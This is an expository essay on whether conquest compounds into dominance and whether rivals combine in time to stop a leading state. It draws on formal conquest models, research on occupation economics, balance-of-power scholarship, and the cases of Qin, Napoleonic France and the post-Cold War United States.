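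Poor-rewarding contests can stay peaceful. With three equal kingdoms at γ = 0.5, a ruler who fights the other two in turn has a 29 per cent chance of taking everything, compared with 41 per cent for one who waits and fights the winner, so each would prefer that another ruler start. Peace can last if each ruler expects that a single war would set off fighting until only one kingdom was left, and that they would lose more than they would gain from their part in it. When Dziubiński and colleagues calculated the outcome for randomly drawn sets of ten kingdoms, peace was more common when resources were more equal.

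One very rich kingdom ends the peace, because the others will fight for such a large prize. The result is again a single ruler, but this concentration doesn't mean that the leader's advantage compounded. When γ is close to zero, the ruler who wins everything does so largely by luck, since all the rulers have nearly the same expected holding at the end, whatever they started with.

### Taking one province at a time

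Few wars transfer a whole kingdom at once. In a 2019 version of the paper, Dziubiński and colleagues let a victorious attacker take only the province it attacked, while a defeated attacker loses the province it attacked from. Both sides still use all their resources in each battle. A single ruler then emerges in both poor-rewarding and rich-rewarding contests. They prove this for two rulers on any connected map, and for three or more if every province borders every other.

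The argument for two rulers is that a fight to the finish only redistributes what they already have between them. If one ruler expects to lose by it, the other must expect to gain and will keep attacking. Peace is possible only if each expects a fight to leave them with exactly what they already have.

Suppose the two rulers hold 3 and 2 provinces of equal value and γ = 0.5. The richer side has a 55 per cent chance of winning the first battle. If it wins, it has a 67 per cent chance of winning the next battle and ending the war. If it loses, it still has 2 provinces and can recover. It wins all 5 provinces 64 per cent of the time, so it ends with 3.22 on average. A single battle for the whole territory would give it an average of 2.75.

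In this example, the richer ruler gains at any γ above zero. Losing one fight no longer eliminates it, so it can use its small advantage in several fights, and each province it wins adds to that advantage. When luck matters a lot, the stronger side should therefore prefer many small fights and the weaker side one big one.

This looks at odds with Fearon's model, in which two states settle on a lasting division if returns to territory are low enough. But war in Fearon's model is a single destructive gamble for everything, while the battles here destroy nothing and can go on until one side is gone. The advantage from fighting piecemeal is also only about 7 per cent of the richer ruler's holding in the example, so quite small losses in each battle would eliminate it.

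### What a conqueror gets to keep

Dziubiński and colleagues added war losses in a 2020 version, with each war destroying a fixed fraction of the combined resources. At γ = 2, a state with 3 units still gains by attacking one with 2 if the fraction is below 13 per cent, but a state with 10 units gains by attacking one with 9 only if the fraction is below 5 per cent. Very small neighbours can also be safe, because the prize may be worth less than the damage. In one example, two large kingdoms stay at peace because neither finds it worth conquering the small one between them, and they have no other way to reach each other.

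The basic model also has no defensive alliances. When the larger side nearly always wins and anyone can join an alliance, Dziubiński and colleagues find that a single ruler emerges only if one kingdom starts with more than half of all resources, which is much harder to achieve than a small lead. A kingdom can win with a smaller share if allies must border one another. For example, in a row of nine kingdoms, the middle one might have 5 units and the others 1 each. The middle kingdom has only 38 per cent of the total, but it separates its enemies into two groups with 4 units each and can defeat each group in turn.

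People also resist leaders when they have no formal alliance against them. In *Ruling the Roost*, Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024) had groups of six students compete in a series of elections, each for a position that paid its holder over the next five rounds. In one version, candidates could offer voters their current earnings from these positions. Winning an election then raised a player's chance of winning later ones by about 13 percentage points, judging by tied elections in which the winner was picked at random. When candidates could not make such offers, winning lowered the chance by about 7 points.

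The most successful player in each group won about half the elections with vote-buying and a fifth without it. This was less dominance than the theory predicted, since the first winner should have won every later election if players cared only about their own earnings. Players often came to hold at least four of the five current positions, but they kept them for about 10 rounds on average instead of the predicted 25. In 70 per cent of cases, their dominance ended when voters chose a challenger who had offered them less than the dominant player had. This is encouraging for anyone trying to stop a leader, although doing so is easier than usual in a group of six where everyone can see who is winning.

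The conquest models leave out revolt and the costs of rule. A captured province serves its new ruler as well as it served the old one, immediately and for ever. If a captured unit is worth only a fraction v of a unit the conqueror already held, the richer side gains from a winner-takes-all fight only when

v > (b/a)^(γ − 1)

where a is the richer side's holding and b the poorer side's. At γ = 2, a state with 3 units attacking one with 2 needs captured resources to keep at least two thirds of their value. A state with 10 units attacking one with 9 needs them to keep 90 per cent.

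## Do captured resources pay for further expansion?

The share of a province's value that survives conquest depends on what the province produces and how much force its new ruler needs to extract that output. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a resource cumulative if having it helps a state protect or acquire other resources. A resource's cumulativity is its usefulness minus the cost of extracting it, including the cost of policing and administering the land it comes from. If extraction costs more than the resource is worth, cumulativity is negative, and the conquest leaves the state with less to spend on the next one.

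Most resources are worth less to a conqueror than to their previous owner, because conquered people work slowly, hide what they produce or fight back. Van Evera calls this gap the transfer discount. There are exceptions, such as Kashmir, which has a Muslim majority and would probably cost Pakistan less to govern than it costs India.

In modern times industry has been by far the most cumulative resource, because a state can't equip a first-rank army without it. Captured weapons are also cumulative if the conqueror can use them. Three of the ten Panzer divisions that led Germany's attack on France in 1940 used vehicles looted from Czechoslovakia. Labour, raw materials, bases and buffer land can be cumulative too, but their value changes with technology. When navies switched to steam, coaling stations became militarily important and timber for masts no longer was.

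Van Evera thinks that since 1945 most resources have become less useful for gaining or protecting other resources. A state with a secure nuclear force can destroy an attacker however much land or industry either side holds. Nationalism and cheap small arms have made conquered people more willing and able to resist, and modern armies get little use out of disloyal conscripts. Industrial economies have also become better at replacing lost imports, so they have less need to own their suppliers. But the growth of cities has made conquered people easier to control, because towns are easier to police than countryside.

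Van Evera judges that governments have more often than not exaggerated cumulativity, the extent to which captured resources help a state make further conquests, though he notes that scholars have paid the question little attention. Germany and Japan wanted empires in the 1930s partly to withstand blockades, and American officials in the Cold War feared that losing one poor country would mean losing the next. However, Van Evera thinks the leaders of the 1940s were right about the value of industrial regions to a conqueror.

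### What Germany took from Western Europe

Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examines five occupations of industrial societies: Germany in Belgium and its neighbours in the First World War, the Allies in the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi Germany in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe. It compares what each occupier extracted with what it spent on keeping control, but leaves out the cost of the conquest, retaliation by other states and the military value of the land.

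The Nazi occupation was very profitable on this measure. Germany extracted, net of occupation costs, an average of 33 per cent of prewar national output a year from its main western and central European conquests. Over roughly the same period, it put 52 per cent of its own prewar output into the war, so a conquered economy was worth about 63 per cent as much to the German war effort as a German economy of the same size.

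That percentage is an estimate of v in the rule from the conquest models. The rule then gives the smallest lead in resources at which attacking such a country pays, if the winner takes everything and the war destroys nothing:

| Conquered economy | Net extraction, share of prewar output | Value relative to Germany's own (v) | Lead needed at γ = 2 | Lead needed at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Belgium | 44% | 0.85 | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
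| Average | 33% | 0.63 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Denmark | 19% | 0.37 | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |

Germany was far bigger than most of these countries, so the transfer discount did little to discourage attacks on them. The discount matters much more against an opponent of nearly equal strength, and a state seeking control eventually has to beat such an opponent.

Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* describes how Germany obtained goods and money from occupied France. When a French factory sold goods to Germany, the Germans recorded a debt in a clearing account instead of paying in gold or foreign currency. The French authorities paid the factory by creating money, so France bore the cost partly through inflation. Germany also charged France for the occupation and spent a considerable share of that money on the war against the Soviet Union.

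Foreign funds covered a quarter to a third of Germany's costs in the Second World War. The historian Götz Aly claimed that plunder paid for 70 per cent, but Tooze questions that figure in *Solicitous dictatorship*. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth, a difference that Scherner and White attribute to politics. By 1943 half of the French workforce worked for the German war effort.

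Resources captured in the west helped Germany mount a bigger campaign in the east. Germany still lost, because its attacks also brought in enemies with far more resources than it had captured.

### Is ruthlessness enough?

Liberman argues that a modern society is easier to exploit than a poor one if the occupier is ruthless enough. A rich country has more to take, and most of its people can't grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Good transport and communications also help the police punish resistance quickly. Scherner and White likewise report that Germany mobilised resources more thoroughly in the more developed countries it occupied.

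Conquest didn't pay in Belgium in the First World War or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation. Liberman attributes both failures to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. That may be right, but it is hard to refute unless someone measures ruthlessness separately from the amount extracted.

Liberman leaves out costs that also affect whether conquest can fund further expansion. If a war costs the attacker as much as the victim produces in a year, an occupation that extracts 33 per cent of annual output takes about three years to recover that cost. He accepts that conquest typically doesn't pay once the costs of seizing territory and the actions of rivals are included.

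Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, raises the further problem that Liberman could study only countries that had been conquered. A population that puts up little resistance to an invasion may also put up little resistance to an occupation, so Germany's easy exploitation of France is weak evidence of how Britain would have behaved if the Germans had landed there.

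This selection bias weakens Liberman's general conclusion, but it also gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. An expanding state usually attacks the easy targets first. The countries it leaves for later are harder to conquer and, if Brooks is right, will also yield less once conquered.

### Economies that are harder to loot

Van Evera argued that a modern occupier would have to ban computers, photocopiers and foreign travel to prevent organised resistance, and that these bans would ruin the economy. Liberman replied that video cameras and computerised records help the police more than the resistance. Brooks thinks Liberman is right about this, but that the most advanced economies would yield less to an occupier even if nobody resisted.

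One reason is that skilled work is hard to supervise. A guard can see whether a labourer is digging, but can't tell whether an engineer is thinking or avoiding work. Close supervision also tends to discourage innovation, as does the risk that the new ruler will confiscate whatever an investor builds. These losses grow over time, so they matter more to a conqueror that wants to use a captured economy for decades than to one that wants a few years of weapons.

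Brooks also points to the way companies spread production across countries. An invader could once capture nearly everything needed to make a car. If the engine, body and transmission now come from three different countries, the conqueror of one might get only a transmission factory whose foreign customers will soon look for a safer supplier. Alliances between companies also disperse research. In American data, production appears most dispersed in industries such as electronics and machinery, which would be especially useful to a conqueror.

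Foreign investment is a cheaper way to get some of the benefits of conquest. By 1989 American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks thinks this helps explain why the United States has no interest in conquering Canada.

Liberman's strongest case can't settle whether Brooks is right about highly advanced economies, because the economies that Germany exploited were industrial and agricultural. Brooks's own argument is mostly deduction, since nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since the Second World War. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, it searched the computers in Kuwait City and found that the money in the bank accounts had already gone abroad. But Kuwait's main resource was oil, which Van Evera thinks takes less policing to extract than a farm surplus.

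A study summarised by PoliSciData found, across 160 regression models, that states whose economies depend on land compete more for territory. It suggests that the falling share of such states helps explain the decline of large conquests. But the results are evidence of what governments want, and governments may be wrong about what conquest would bring them.

### Empires that need subsidies

Brooks and Liberman disagree most about the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the Second World War, but not much from the other countries it occupied. Later, it subsidized its Eastern European allies instead. A RAND study cited by Brooks estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national output in 1980, with 64 per cent of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was shocked by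 a report that subsidies to these allies were still $17 billion a year.

Liberman argues that the Soviet empire did not run at a loss, because the East European states spent more on their armies than they received in subsidies, and those armies added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that the armies would have fought loyally for a state that had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Brooks seems to have the better argument, although nobody can say exactly how many Soviet troops in the region were there to keep order and how many were there to face NATO.

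The Soviet case doesn't fit Liberman's argument well, because the empire was a burden even though its rulers were ruthless and strikes were uncommon. It also isn't clear support for Brooks's theory about modern production, since Eastern Europe lagged well behind the West. Moscow may simply have paid the subsidies to keep people quiet.

The four Ukrainian regions that Russia annexed in 2022 were due to receive 483 billion roubles in federal subsidies in 2023, more than 90 per cent of their budgets, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Federal secrets* (2023). Bartosiewicz's *Testing the limits* gives an expected figure of about 340 billion roubles ($4 billion) for 2026. The regions could be raising more of their own revenue, but Russia's budget problems could also explain the fall. According to the Ukrainian outlet Most, a Russian deputy prime minister expects these budgets to reach the average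 balance of a Russian region only by 2036.

The occupied regions are therefore a net cost to the Russian budget, although 340 billion roubles is only about 0.16 per cent of Russia's annual output. The fighting costs far more. Bartosiewicz estimates that Russia's regional governments alone spend at least 840 billion roubles a year on recruitment payments and war-related benefits.

These budgets leave out much of what Russia gets from the land, including minerals and military routes. Kyiv Post's *Putin Builds 'New Russia' in Occupied Ukraine, Tightening Grip on Seized Land* reports that Russia allocated $11.8 billion to the four regions under national development programmes for 2024–26, nearly three times the combined total for about 20 other regions. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Rebuilding Occupied Ukraine for Extraction* finds that this money appears to go more towards integration, logistics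 and mining than towards civilian recovery. A province that loses money can still help its occupier expand if it has a railway that supplies the front.

### How distance limits a conqueror

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding described a loss-of-strength gradient, meaning the amount of strength a state loses with each unit of distance from home. Suppose two capitals are D kilometres apart, the states have strengths A and B at home, and each loses c units of strength per kilometre. They are equally strong at this distance from the first capital:

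D/2 + (A − B)/(2c)

If two states each have 100 units of strength, their capitals are 1,000 kilometres apart and each loses 2 units for every 100 kilometres from its capital, the border settles halfway between the capitals. If one state then gains one unit, it can push the border 25 kilometres towards the other's capital.

Boulding's formula doesn't cover the case where captured land adds to strength. Suppose each 100-kilometre strip is worth 1 unit to its original owner and 0.6 to a conqueror, close to the average German rate. By taking 25 kilometres, the first state gains 0.15 units and its rival loses 0.25. That moves the border another 10 kilometres, and the gains from those 10 move it another 4. The steps keep shrinking, and the border stops about 42 kilometres from where it started.

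If better transport cuts the loss of strength to 0.8 units per 100 kilometres, the first advance is 62.5 kilometres, and it brings in just enough strength for another of the same length. The border then moves all the way to the rival's capital. In general, if a kilometre of land is worth s to its original owner and sv to the conqueror, the advance keeps going when

s(1 + v) ≥ 2c

Conquest compounds if land is valuable, keeps its value when captured and can be reached without much loss of strength. Land that is worthless to the conqueror can still help against its former owner, who is weaker without it, but not against anyone else. At the original gradient, each kilometre captured moves the border with the same rival by another 0.4 kilometres, but would initially move the border with a third state by only 0.15. If holding the land takes more resources than it yields, the conqueror loses ground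 to the third state.

### Where expansion stops

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that a state expands until the cost of the next gain equals or exceeds its benefit. After that, the cost of defending its position tends to grow faster than its economy. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) described a related problem, "imperial overstretch", in which a state has more interests and obligations than it can defend at once.

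A ruler can easily miss the point at which new provinces start to cost more than they yield. Suppose an empire is a circle with the capital in the middle. Each province yields 10 units a year and costs 1 unit a year to hold for every 100 kilometres between it and the capital. A province 1,000 kilometres away breaks even, so the surplus is largest if expansion stops there. If the empire keeps expanding, profits from the inner provinces can hide the losses further out. The total surplus disappears only when the radius reaches 1,500 kilometres, and by then the empire has more than twice as much land as it had when the surplus was largest.

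Some rulers may see the losses and keep expanding anyway. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder argued that the groups that profit from expansion, such as armies, colonial officials and certain industries, are often better organised than the taxpayers who fund it. These groups trade support for each other's projects, so the state takes on more than any one of them wanted. They also spread the belief that gains and losses snowball, which helps explain why governments overestimate how much they do.

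If an empire quadruples its area without changing shape, its border only doubles in length, so it has less border to guard per province. But troops and orders have to travel further, and officials have more subordinates to watch. The empire is also likely to include more people who don't identify with its rulers, so a revolt in one place can tie down forces needed in another.

Better administration can reduce some of these costs. Honest tax collectors raise more revenue from each province, and better roads lower the cost of governing distant ones. Local elites can govern more cheaply than foreign officials, but they need a reason to cooperate. Marcum (2015) argues in *To Dictate the Peace* that they expect significant negative consequences, at home and abroad, if they agree to an occupier's demands. An empire may have to compensate them, as the Soviet Union perhaps did with its subsidies.

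In the circular empire, a 20 per cent increase in yields moves the best stopping point from 1,000 to 1,200 kilometres, which adds 44 per cent more land. Halving the cost of distance instead moves it to 2,000 kilometres and quadruples the land. Either reform can start a new round of expansion, even after a long period without growth. But as long as provinces cost more to hold the further away they are, and distant provinces are no richer than near ones, conquest still stops paying beyond some distance.

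## Do rivals combine in time to stop a leader?

Even where conquest is profitable, it gives other states a reason to stop the conqueror. The rivals of a dominant company can ask a regulator to break it up, but states have no government above them, so they have to deal with a dominant state themselves. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that they generally do. He thought that states that want to survive and have nobody else to protect them will keep producing a balance of power as they try to stay safe, even if none of them intends to. He therefore expected that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another."

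States can balance against a leader in two ways. They can build up their own strength (internal balancing), for example by enlarging the army, developing the economy or copying the leader's methods. They can also form alliances or weaken the leader's (external balancing). If Waltz is right, a leader's losses rise with its size, as in the logistic curve, and its growth stops before it gains control.

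Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states respond to threat, which depends on another state's strength but also on how close it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive it seems. That would explain why Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower. It also suggests that a leader can avoid opposition by growing in ways that don't alarm anyone. Hui objects in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) that power and threat amount to the same thing if strong states expand whenever they can.

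States can try to balance against a leader and fail, because a coalition can form and still lose. A balance can also result without a coalition if the leader ruins itself. When a coalition forms can also affect whether small gains add up to control.

### Why coalitions come late or not at all

A coalition against a leader protects every state that the leader might attack next, including those that contribute nothing. Suppose five states would each lose 4 units if the leader won, and stopping it takes 12 units in total. If they share the burden equally, each contributes 2.4 units to save 4. But no state would contribute all 12 alone, and each would rather stay out while the other four contribute 3 each. If two stay out, the remaining three contribute 4 each and only break even. If a third stays out, the last two would have to contribute 6 each to save 4, so the coalition collapses.

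Free riding is especially tempting for distant states. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out that the leader's neighbours are its likeliest victims and can fight defensively, while a distant state has to pay to move its forces within reach. Salami tactics probably make the problem worse, since each small gain hurts one victim and does little harm to everyone else.

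Some states go further and join the leader, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Very weak states may do it to survive, and stronger ones to get a share of the spoils. When rivals balance against a leader, they push back harder as it grows, which is negative feedback. Bandwagoning creates positive feedback because each new partner strengthens the leader and makes resistance look less promising to the next state.

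Rivals may also disagree about whom to fear. If several states want to dominate, an alliance against the strongest may help the second strongest do so instead. A state may prefer a powerful but distant partner to a weaker enemy on its border.

A leader can exploit all these problems by buying off one opponent at a time. Its rivals could copy whatever made it strong, but reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt somebody powerful inside it, such as nobles who would lose their offices. Kaufman and colleagues observe that competition can force a state to adapt or perish, but doesn't determine which it will do.

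### Armies and navies

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) tested the theory on five centuries of great-power alliances. They found that coalitions often formed against a state threatening to dominate Europe, but much less often against a leader in the global maritime system. When power at sea was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller, and great powers were more likely to ally with the leader than against it.

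Even on land, great powers systematically balanced against a leading European power only when it approached hegemony, according to *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007). A state could therefore become the strongest in Europe and keep adding small gains to its lead without facing a coalition, at least until it came close to hegemony.

Levy and Thompson's explanation is that armies and navies threaten different things. A large army can cross a border, seize land and overthrow a government. A leading sea power has a smaller army and mostly wants access to markets. It usually also has the leading economy, as the Netherlands did in the seventeenth century and Britain did later. Other states therefore gain from trading with it and can ask for its help against a dangerous neighbour. In 1915 the writer Norman Angell argued that the world feared German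 militarism more than British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

Levy and Thompson are explaining relations among great powers, but sea powers also conquered a great deal of territory from everyone else, including people in India. Britain built the largest empire in history mostly in places where no other great power felt that its own survival was at stake. Even so, it didn't escape coalitions entirely. France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought it during the American War of Independence.

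The effect of navies is also hard to separate from that of distance, because leading sea powers have tended to have water between themselves and their rivals. And some countries allied with Britain to oppose France or Germany, so coalitions against sea powers may be rare partly because states were balancing against land powers. Sea powers might face more opposition when no land power seems threatening.

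Other scholars doubt that balancing protected Europe even on land. Hui cites several who think balancing against Napoleon was very weak, and John Vasquez, who says overexpansion defeated him. Napoleon did have many allies at the height of his power. Hui replies that a state seeking to rule everyone must sooner or later attack its allies and neutral states too, so its expansion can't be dismissed as a mistake that a wiser ruler would have avoided. Both explanations depend on other states eventually fighting back.

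### Eight older systems

Waltz developed his theory mainly from European history but claimed that it applied everywhere. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested that claim with eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance. The cases in the companion book by Kaufman and colleagues include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

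Kaufman and colleagues test the theory in two ways. They check whether power stayed divided among several states, and whether states at least tried to stop the leader. They count an action as balancing only if it was aimed at a state that might dominate the whole system. An alliance with that state against a local enemy counts as bandwagoning. Their cases repeatedly ended in hegemony, so the theory's prediction about outcomes fails, regardless of what the states were trying to do.

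Kaufman and colleagues emphasize administrative capacity, meaning how well a ruler can govern and tax what it has conquered. Where rulers got better at this, empires grew larger and lasted longer. Administrative capacity also determines whether captured resources can fund further expansion, so a coalition is most likely to be too late when conquest is most profitable.

They also stress that systems can expand. An empire that pushes outward meets peoples previously outside the system, who may form states to resist it. Russia and the United States repeatedly intervened from the edges of the modern European system to block a state that was close to dominating its centre. A leader's share of the system can therefore fall even if it loses no territory, because the system has grown.

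Geography had no consistent effect. The Aegean Sea hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, but Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route. Mountains didn't stop the Medes from uniting Iran, and the city-states of flat Sumer resisted absorption about as well as those of mountainous Greece.

A weakness of the study is that it counts very different degrees of domination as "hegemony". Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and include the loose authority that Ming China had over Korea and Vietnam. The other states could presumably have overruled many of these hegemons by uniting, so those hegemons lacked control in the strict sense. The cases are better evidence that leaders often escape coalitions than that they become unstoppable.

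Defenders of the theory can also restrict it to Europe, though this gives up Waltz's claim that it holds everywhere. Levy and Thompson think it applies to the European system and perhaps to some other continental ones, and they attribute the European pattern to arrangements that probably don't generalise. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that together they give strong grounds for rejecting balance as the normal condition of international politics. Realists have responded partly by counting more kinds of behaviour as balancing, but Nexon thinks even a broad definition doesn't reconcile the theory with the evidence.

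### How Qin got past its rivals

The best-documented case of rivals failing to stop a leader is ancient China. Hui compares the Chinese states from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both systems had many independent states that fought constantly and changed alliances, but in China one state, Qin, conquered all the others.

Hui describes two competing logics. Under the logic of balancing, coalitions hold a leader back, as do the rising costs of expansion that Gilpin described. Under the logic of domination, the leader overcomes these obstacles by dividing, deceiving or terrorising its opponents and by reforming its own government. Hui considers the reforms most important because they allow a state to fight more wars, win more of them and profit from its conquests.

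Balancing prevailed among the Chinese states for three centuries. Qi led an alliance that checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked Chu again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but overextended itself and fell to its neighbour Yue. Wei became the leading state and attacked its neighbours in the 350s and 340s, until Qi intervened and defeated it. An observer in 340 BC could reasonably have concluded that no state would ever dominate China.

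Qin was one of the weaker great powers and had lost strategic land to Wei. From 356 BC it carried out reforms that were largely modelled on its rivals' but went further. It removed the nobility from government and set up a hierarchy of officials that reached down to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, taxed nearly everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion.

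Qin then started many more of the wars involving great powers. Its share rose from 11 of 161 (7 per cent) between 656 and 357 BC to 51 of 95 (54 per cent) between 356 and 221 BC. It won 47 of those 51 wars, and alliances responded to them only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the three that beat it didn't do enough damage to stop its rise.

Qin first took land close to home and used it as a base for the next campaign, so it never had to fight far from its own territory. This reduced the loss of strength with distance that Boulding described. Qin's aims also looked modest at first. It said it only wanted to regain its place among the great powers, and its past losses made the claim fairly believable.

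Qin's six main rivals fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars in this period, and Qin often invaded when its target was already busy elsewhere. From the 330s onward, diplomats proposed an alliance of the weaker states, a policy known as *hezong*. Qin responded with bribes and false promises. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. The king accepted, but Qin gave him only six *li*. He angrily attacked Qin and lost, and Qi did not help him.

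The rivals fell behind one or two at a time:

| Year (BC) | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | Qin seizes Wei's commander at peace talks, then takes land | Wei falls behind Qin |
| 312 | Chu leaves its alliance with Qi and loses to Qin | Chu falls behind Qin |
| 293 | Qin destroys the best troops of Han and Wei | Neither is a great power any longer |
| 284 | An alliance devastates Qi | Qin is clearly the main threat |
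| 279 | Qin takes the western half of Chu | Zhao, which had agreed to peace, doesn't intervene |
| 260 | Qin bribes Zhao's officials to dismiss its commander, then crushes its army | The last strong rival is beaten |
| 257 | Qin holds about half the territory in the system | The other six combined are no longer a match for it |

The alliance of 284 BC was probably the most effective coalition of the period, but it targeted Qi, which was the wrong state. Qi had been more powerful than Qin until 288, and Qin helped direct the other states' fears toward Qi. The alliance brought down the leader, as Waltz would expect, but it also removed the strongest obstacle to Qin, the runner-up.

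By the time Qin's rivals all recognised it as the main threat, most were too weak to do much about it. Qin also killed large numbers of defeated soldiers so that its enemies couldn't rebuild their armies. Han and Wei began giving up land without a fight. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived during the last decades of the wars, thought that a state that joined Qin would lose territory until it had none left, while one that joined the alliance against Qin would exhaust its army to rescue hopeless neighbours.

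Qin's share of territory is only a rough guide to when it gained control. In 247 BC, ten years after Qin had reached about half the territory, an alliance under a single commander from Wei drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui regards unification as more or less inevitable only after the alliance dissolved.

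In 236 BC Qin switched from small gains to rapid conquest. Its adviser Li Si warned the king that the other states might recover and unite if Qin continued slowly. Qin conquered Han in 230 and Qi, the last of the six rival states, in 221. Bressler and colleagues attribute this nine-year conquest partly to better siege methods, but more than a century of smaller gains had already reduced Han and Wei to the size of single prefectures.

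After Qin had defeated its rivals, expansion still caused problems at home. The First Emperor went on conquering beyond the old states' frontiers, and the taxes and forced labour this required set off rebellions. His dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, 15 years after unification. The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using the administration Qin had left behind.

### Why Europe stayed divided

European rulers also tried to divide their opponents, but Hui thinks they built much weaker states. When France and the Habsburgs began fighting over Italy in the 1490s, they hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but weakened the state later. Mercenaries mutinied when their pay was late, lenders took over future tax revenue, and men who had bought their offices kept much of the money they collected. Both sides were often close to bankruptcy and could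 rarely hold what they conquered, so wars tended to end with little change in territory.

France might have taken a different path in the 1440s, when Charles VII created a standing cavalry and sharply raised taxes. But he kept mercenaries in the infantry and continued to sell offices, and buying back the offices and repaying the loans later became too expensive for his successors.

Prussia and Russia did reform, and they joined Austria in partitioning Poland. After the Revolution, France went much further, with conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit. By 1810 Napoleon dominated most of the continent. Hui argues that Napoleon still fell short because France had little experience with its new methods and because the states it conquered had weaker administrations than those Qin took over, which made them harder to absorb. Britain could also borrow on a large scale and used the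 money to draw away Napoleon's allies.

Those allies mattered because France couldn't fill its armies alone. Napoleon relied on allies for half of the 600,000 troops he used to attack Russia in 1812. Qin had raised 600,000 from its own population to conquer Chu, although all the Chinese states together had perhaps 20 million people and France had about 25 million. Needing allies also made it harder for Napoleon to be ruthless, because a defeated enemy might soon be a useful ally. Prussia and Austria kept enough strength to rebuild their armies and turn on him.

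Hui rejects some simpler explanations for the difference between China and Europe. Geography doesn't obviously account for it, since China also had large rivers and mountain ranges. Weapons are an unlikely explanation, because if ancient ones favoured conquest, artillery should have too. The Chinese states shared a civilisation, but so did the states of Christian Europe.

These replies weaken each rival explanation but don't rule out a combination of them. We can't tell from two cases that differ in so many ways how much of Qin's success came from taxes and how much from lies or massacres. Hui also allows that the result could have gone either way in both places, which is sensible as history but makes the theory hard to refute. The strongest part of the argument is the comparison of what each state could raise from its own people, because Hui can point to administrative differences that existed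 before anyone knew who would win.

### Size, speed and intent

European coalitions seem to have responded to size, but only when a land power was already close to dominating. Whether rivals can safely wait that long depends on how the leader grows. In the earlier example of a leader with 10 units and five rivals with 9 each, where growth rises with the square of size, the leader starts with 18 per cent of the total and needs half to match the other five combined. It takes about 4.63 units of time to reach a third, and only another 0.23 to reach a half. If the rivals wait until the leader has a third, 95 per cent of the time before it matches them has passed. If they act when it has a quarter, about 14 per cent of that time remains.

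If the leader's share rose by the same amount in each period instead, rivals who acted when it reached a third would have just over half of the time left. The same rule can therefore be safe against steady growth but nearly useless against compounding, because a compounding leader gains fastest at the end.

Qin's rise was less abrupt than that. It took 99 years from its first reforms to hold half the territory, and the other states identified it as the main threat after 72 years. A coalition of strong states would have had plenty of time to stop it in the remaining 27 years, but by then the others were too weak. They had lost much of their strength by repeatedly attacking each other.

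How openly a state shows its aims seems to affect when rivals combine against it at least as much as its size does. Qin borrowed familiar reforms and claimed to want only its old position, and for decades its rivals paid it less attention than they should have. Revolutionary France overthrew its monarchy and organised its army in a way Europe had never seen, and Hui thinks this provoked a stronger response. But a state's aims are easier to read once its wars are over, so we can't tell from these cases how much intent matters on its own.

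The effect of speed is more ambiguous. Slow growth causes less alarm but gives rivals time to copy the leader and unite, while fast growth may be over before they can act. Qin grew slowly while a coalition could still have beaten it, and quickly once a coalition probably couldn't. Most leaders don't know when they have reached that point, and a state that speeds up too early may alarm its rivals into uniting while they can still beat it.

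### The United States after the Cold War

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had a larger military lead than any other state in modern history. Many realists expected other powers to combine against it, and in 2000 Kenneth Waltz still called the imbalance "unnatural." In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that France's entire foreign policy aimed at a world "composed of several poles, not just one." Yet the great powers formed no military alliance against the United States, and most of the rich ones remained its allies.

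Levy and Thompson don't find the lack of a coalition against the United States puzzling, since it is a sea power and mostly wants markets, not its rivals' land. That fits the historical pattern, though the United States has also stationed large armies in Europe and Asia. William Wohlforth argues that its lead was too big for rivals to counter. Allies remain separate states however large their combined forces look on paper, and the potential members were mostly neighbours with reasons to fear each other. Nuclear weapons may also explain it, because Russia and China can each deter an invasion without help, so neither needs a coalition to survive.

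If the size of the United States' lead kept other states from balancing against it, opposition should grow as the lead shrinks. If they tolerated the United States because it left their territory alone, opposition should depend more on how it behaves.

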